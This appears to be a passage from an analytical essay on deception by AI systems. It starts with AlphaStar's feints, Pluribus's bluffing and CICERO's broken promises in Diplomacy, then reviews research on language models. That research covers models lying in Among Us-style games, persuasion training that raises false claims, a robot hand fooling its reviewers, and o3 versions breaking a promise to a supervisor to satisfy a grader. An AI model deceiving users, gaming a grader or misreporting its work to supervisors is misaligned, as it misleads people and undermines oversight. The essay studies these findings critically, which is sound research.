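The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats what deception is and whether it is wrong as separate questions. The distinction matters for feints because StarCraft players accept that their opponents will try to mislead them about where the army is, and they intend to do the same. Starace and colleagues place deception at the lowest end of their risk scale when it happens in a bounded setting and the participants know about it beforehand. A player who loses a base to a feint has no grounds for complaint, even if the feint meets every definition of deception.

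This consent covers moves in the game and little else. If a player typed that they were conceding and then attacked when the opponent relaxed, the opponent could fairly object. DeepMind's decision to hide which accounts belonged to AlphaStar needed separate justification, because it concerned who was playing. Blizzard, the game's publisher, dealt with this by letting players choose beforehand whether they might be matched with AlphaStar.

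The law of war draws a similar line, even though the stakes are far higher than in a game and the people involved may not have agreed to take part. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses of war, which it describes as acts intended to mislead an adversary, such as camouflage, decoys and mock operations. A feint is a ruse in this sense. The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means inviting them to trust in a protection under the law of war and then betraying that trust. Pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian is perfidy.

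Ruses and perfidy both deceive, but they exploit different things. After a false surrender, which is perfidy, soldiers may stop accepting real surrenders and kill people who would have lived. A feint, which is a ruse, involves no promise and only makes the enemy more careful about interpreting troop movements.

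## What AlphaStar's feints imply for general-purpose AI

If AlphaStar learned to feint because feints helped it win, then training an AI towards a goal can produce misleading behavior that nobody asked for when misleading someone helps reach that goal. Companies now train general-purpose systems such as large language models in a similar way, rewarding them for completing tasks or for giving answers that a grader scores highly. Training could therefore teach a language model to create a false impression wherever doing so would raise its score.

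The argument doesn't depend on StarCraft, and Park and colleagues' *AI Deception* describes cases that support it better than AlphaStar does. In 2017, Meta trained a program to negotiate over a set of items. The program learned to show interest in items it had no use for, so that it could later give them up as a supposed concession. OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, rewarding it when human reviewers approved. The reviewers watched from a single camera angle, and the program learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

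AlphaStar could not have cheated like this, because the game determines who has won. AlphaStar could mislead its opponent, but it could not make a loss count as a win. The robot hand's reward depended on what people believed, as does much of the reward used to train language models.

AlphaStar can only give orders to StarCraft units, so it cannot mislead anyone outside a match. Its opponents expected tricks, and its feints misled neither its developers nor anyone who relied on it for information. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same title, led by researchers at Peking University, traces deception to three things: an incentive, the ability to perceive, plan and act, and a situation that triggers it, such as weak supervision. AlphaStar has these only within a game, while a language model that negotiates, writes reports and answers to supervisors may have them in many settings.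 The Peking survey calls deception inevitable once all three are present, but the experiments on language models don't support a claim that strong.

### Pluribus and CICERO

Pluribus, a poker program by Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, learned to bluff. Park and colleagues describe a hand against five professionals in which Pluribus did not have the best cards but bet so much that the others folded.

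Good poker requires bluffing. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player bets another $100 in the last round. An opponent who calls risks $100 to win $200, so calling is profitable if more than a third of such bets are bluffs. If the player never bluffs, the opponent can safely fold all but the strongest hands. If exactly a third of the bets are bluffs, the opponent gains nothing by calling or folding more often. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, without human games to imitate, so it is better evidence than AlphaStar that training alone can produce such moves. But anyone who knew poker would have expected a strong program to bluff.

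CICERO is more surprising, because Meta had tried to make it honest. *Diplomacy* is a game of conquest in which players make and break alliances. Meta trained CICERO on messages selected for truthfulness and trained it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. Meta's researchers described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful" and said that it would never intentionally backstab an ally.

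Park and colleagues found several counterexamples in the transcripts. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England support if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that England believed the promise and the attack could go ahead. In other games it broke a non-aggression pact with Russia and explained a ten-minute outage by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

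Meta can reply that a player may make a promise sincerely and later change plans. That could explain the broken pact with Russia, but not the promise to England, which CICERO made after agreeing to the attack. The promise to England therefore counts heavily against the claim that CICERO never backstabs intentionally. The claim that CICERO was "largely honest" is harder to refute because it concerns how often CICERO lied, and Park and colleagues give examples but no rate. The girlfriend excuse probably came from imitating how people chat. It misled a player about whether they were talking to a human, which has nothing to do with the rules of *Diplomacy*.

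Park and colleagues argue that CICERO shows systems can learn to deceive even when their developers are trying to make them honest. AlphaStar can't show this, because DeepMind had no reason to prevent feints. CICERO also deceived people in ordinary language, and Park and colleagues worry that its successors might advise politicians and companies. They are right to treat CICERO as the stronger warning, because developers of language models, like Meta with CICERO, rely on selected data and training for honesty. However, *Diplomacy* rewards well-timed betrayal, so Meta's measures had to work against the aim of the game.

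### Language models in games of deception

In *Among Us*, a few players are secretly Impostors, who try to kill the others without being caught. The players meet to discuss whom they suspect and vote to eject someone. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) turns the game into text so that language models can play it by describing their movements and arguing in the meetings.

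Language models lie readily in such games. In *Hoodwinked*, GPT-4 killed another player. When a witness accused it, the model claimed to have been in the bathroom and accused the witness of framing it. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reviews this research and notes that stronger models deceived better in *Hoodwinked* mainly because they argued more persuasively. Milkowski and Weninger (2026) found that models playing *Among Us* relied more on equivocation than on outright lies.

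In *Among Us: A Sandbox for Measuring and Detecting Agentic Deception* (2025), Golechha and Garriga-Alonso detected deception from a model's internal activity, partly with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity. Researchers with access to AlphaStar's network could use probes to look for a representation of what its opponent can see, which replays cannot reveal. *Lies We Can See* adds a three-dimensional version of *Among Us*, which is the closest of these experiments to a feint because models can mislead by how they move as well as by what they say.

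All this deception happens within a game. The rules assign a model the role of Impostor, and an honest Impostor would play badly. The models' ability to lie also came from their general training rather than from playing the game. To test whether deception spreads from games to other settings, researchers would have to train a model to win as an Impostor and then measure its honesty in, say, medical advice or bookkeeping. They would also have to compare it with a model trained for the same amount on a game that doesn't reward lying.

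### Training to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition outside games by training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles. They instructed both models to be truthful throughout. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who chose between two versions of each message, and training made the model more likely to write the version that the majority preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check messages about new products, candidates and articles for false claims.

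The variant had these results:

| Task and model | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

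False claims became more common in five of the six cases, and increased most where the model's performance improved most. But Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate and hardly more persuasive. The paper's headline figures make the link between performance and false claims look more consistent by combining different runs. The paper pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose only 5.7% in the run with that gain. It also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

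Even so, this is a close parallel to AlphaStar outside games. The models gained from beating a rival, and nobody rewarded falsehoods as such. Unlike StarCraft players, customers and voters have not agreed to be misled. The persuasion also worked on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. It is less certain that competition caused the false claims, because El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones. Further training may make a small model less accurate, whatever the training rewards. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate the two effects.

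### Learning to please the grader

Language models often train on tasks that an automatic grader scores, for example by running tests on their code. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this training teaches a model to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy came to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other came to believe the reverse.

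Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so most of its gap came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

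This resembles the test of intention that Ward and colleagues proposed, since it changes what the model believes and checks whether its behavior changes accordingly. Højmark and colleagues also ran a broader test with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's supposed preferences had a growing effect during training, whereas the effect of conflicts between users, leadership and EU law stayed fairly steady. The growing effect of the grader's preferences therefore wasn't just a general increase in responsiveness to documents about anyone's preferences.

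The experiment is directly relevant to the inference from AlphaStar because the model deceived a supervisor to finish a task. However, these versions had no safety training, so the percentages do not apply to the o3 that the public used. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it.

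### When a trait spreads

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how traits spread during training with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In a simplified form, the change in how common a trait is equals

Δp = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for others, w is how strongly training reinforces an answer, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait get more reinforcement. Say that 20% of a model's answers exaggerate, and that exaggerated answers succeed 60% of the time and others 50%. If training reinforces answers in proportion to their success, the share that exaggerate rises to about 23% after one round. If nothing else changes, it reaches about 61% after ten.

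The exaggeration doesn't have to cause the success for training to reinforce it. In a simple simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking*, some actions had a trait that didn't affect the reward but was more common among good actions. Training made the trait more common along with the good actions. A misleading habit could spread in the same way if it happened to accompany competent answers.

This explains how a trait spreads within the training tasks, but not whether it appears outside them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The essay *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reasoning about how to get reward becomes more likely as training tasks become more diverse. Training reinforces this reasoning in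 every task, but it reinforces a task-specific trick only in the task where the trick works.

On this account, AlphaStar is a poor guide to general-purpose systems, partly because it can't act outside StarCraft. It also trained on a single game, so nothing in its training favored a general strategy of misleading others over a habit of sending eight soldiers to the wrong base. Language models train on many kinds of tasks, and if misleading a grader increases reward in enough of them, training would favor the general strategy.

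Some traits trained in one area carry over to others. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) supplemented a model's usual reinforcement learning with a small amount of training in traits such as honesty and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 tests of deception, cheating and other behavior, the model did better than a comparison model given an equal amount of training. Training these traits only in conversations about health also reduced deception in other areas. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) replicated the main results on one open model but found much weaker effects on others.

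These experiments concern good traits, but Jagadeesh and colleagues point to earlier research in which bad ones spread too. For instance, models trained to write insecure code began to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Deception in a game might spread less, because the game permits it. Højmark and colleagues mention inoculation prompting, which makes an unwanted behavior less likely to spread by telling the model during training that the behavior is acceptable there. The rules of *Among Us* or poker could have a similar effect. But inoculation only partly works, and predictions about new settings are unreliable in any case. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and they write that the field lacks a principled understanding of how agents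 will generalise.

### Anecdotes and mental language

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to attribute human traits to the animals, and that AI researchers risk making the same mistakes.

The criticism applies to much of the evidence in Park and colleagues' survey. We can't tell from a few striking messages how often CICERO lied, and describing AlphaStar as "secretly planning" assumes a state of mind that nobody has tested for. The survey's definition of deception doesn't require any claim about a system's state of mind, but it makes relying on anecdotes a bigger problem, because it requires that a system mislead others systematically, which one example cannot establish.

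An anecdote can still prove that something is possible. The robot hand learned to fool its reviewers, which shows that training can produce deception nobody intended. The claim about AlphaStar's feints is too poorly sourced to show even that.

The newer experiments answer the criticism better. El and Zou report how often false claims occurred before and after training, and they check GPT-4o's judgments against those of human evaluators. Højmark and colleagues label their printed transcripts as cherry-picked and base their conclusions on rates, with about 300 trials per condition in the test of promises. They give a practical meaning to what a model "believes" by training opposite claims into two copies and measuring how their behavior differs. Their results could have contradicted their expectations, as vigji's did.

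### Game programs as high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into minimal, limited, high and unacceptable risk. It bans systems with unacceptable risk and imposes special requirements on those with high risk. In the 2023 version of their survey, Park and colleagues propose that any system capable of deception should be classified as high or unacceptable risk by default. They explicitly include special-use systems, naming AlphaStar and CICERO as examples.

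As a high-risk system, AlphaStar would need a risk assessment, technical documentation for regulators, logs and protection against theft. DeepMind could have met these requirements, and it published much of the documentation anyway. Other requirements make little sense for a game. Park and colleagues want systems to flag potentially deceptive outputs to the user and backup systems to correct deceptive behavior. Feints would be useless if a StarCraft program had to announce them or a backup system cancelled them. The same requirements would stop a poker program from bluffing, and classing such programs as an unacceptable risk would ban them.

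Park and colleagues argue that even if AlphaStar and CICERO are harmless outside their games, the research behind them could contribute to deceptive products later. This is plausible for CICERO, which negotiated with people in ordinary language. From AlphaStar, others could mainly reuse the training method, which works whether or not a program has any use for deception. Whether AlphaStar feints is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the research behind it is.

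It would be more sensible to base the risk level on whom a system can mislead and what they could lose. A language model that misreports its work to a supervisor would then rank far above AlphaStar, although both are capable of deception. Park and colleagues also suggest having an ethics board oversee research on games, which might have asked Meta to choose a cooperative game instead of *Diplomacy*. A board could also have asked Meta to count CICERO's broken promises before calling it honest.
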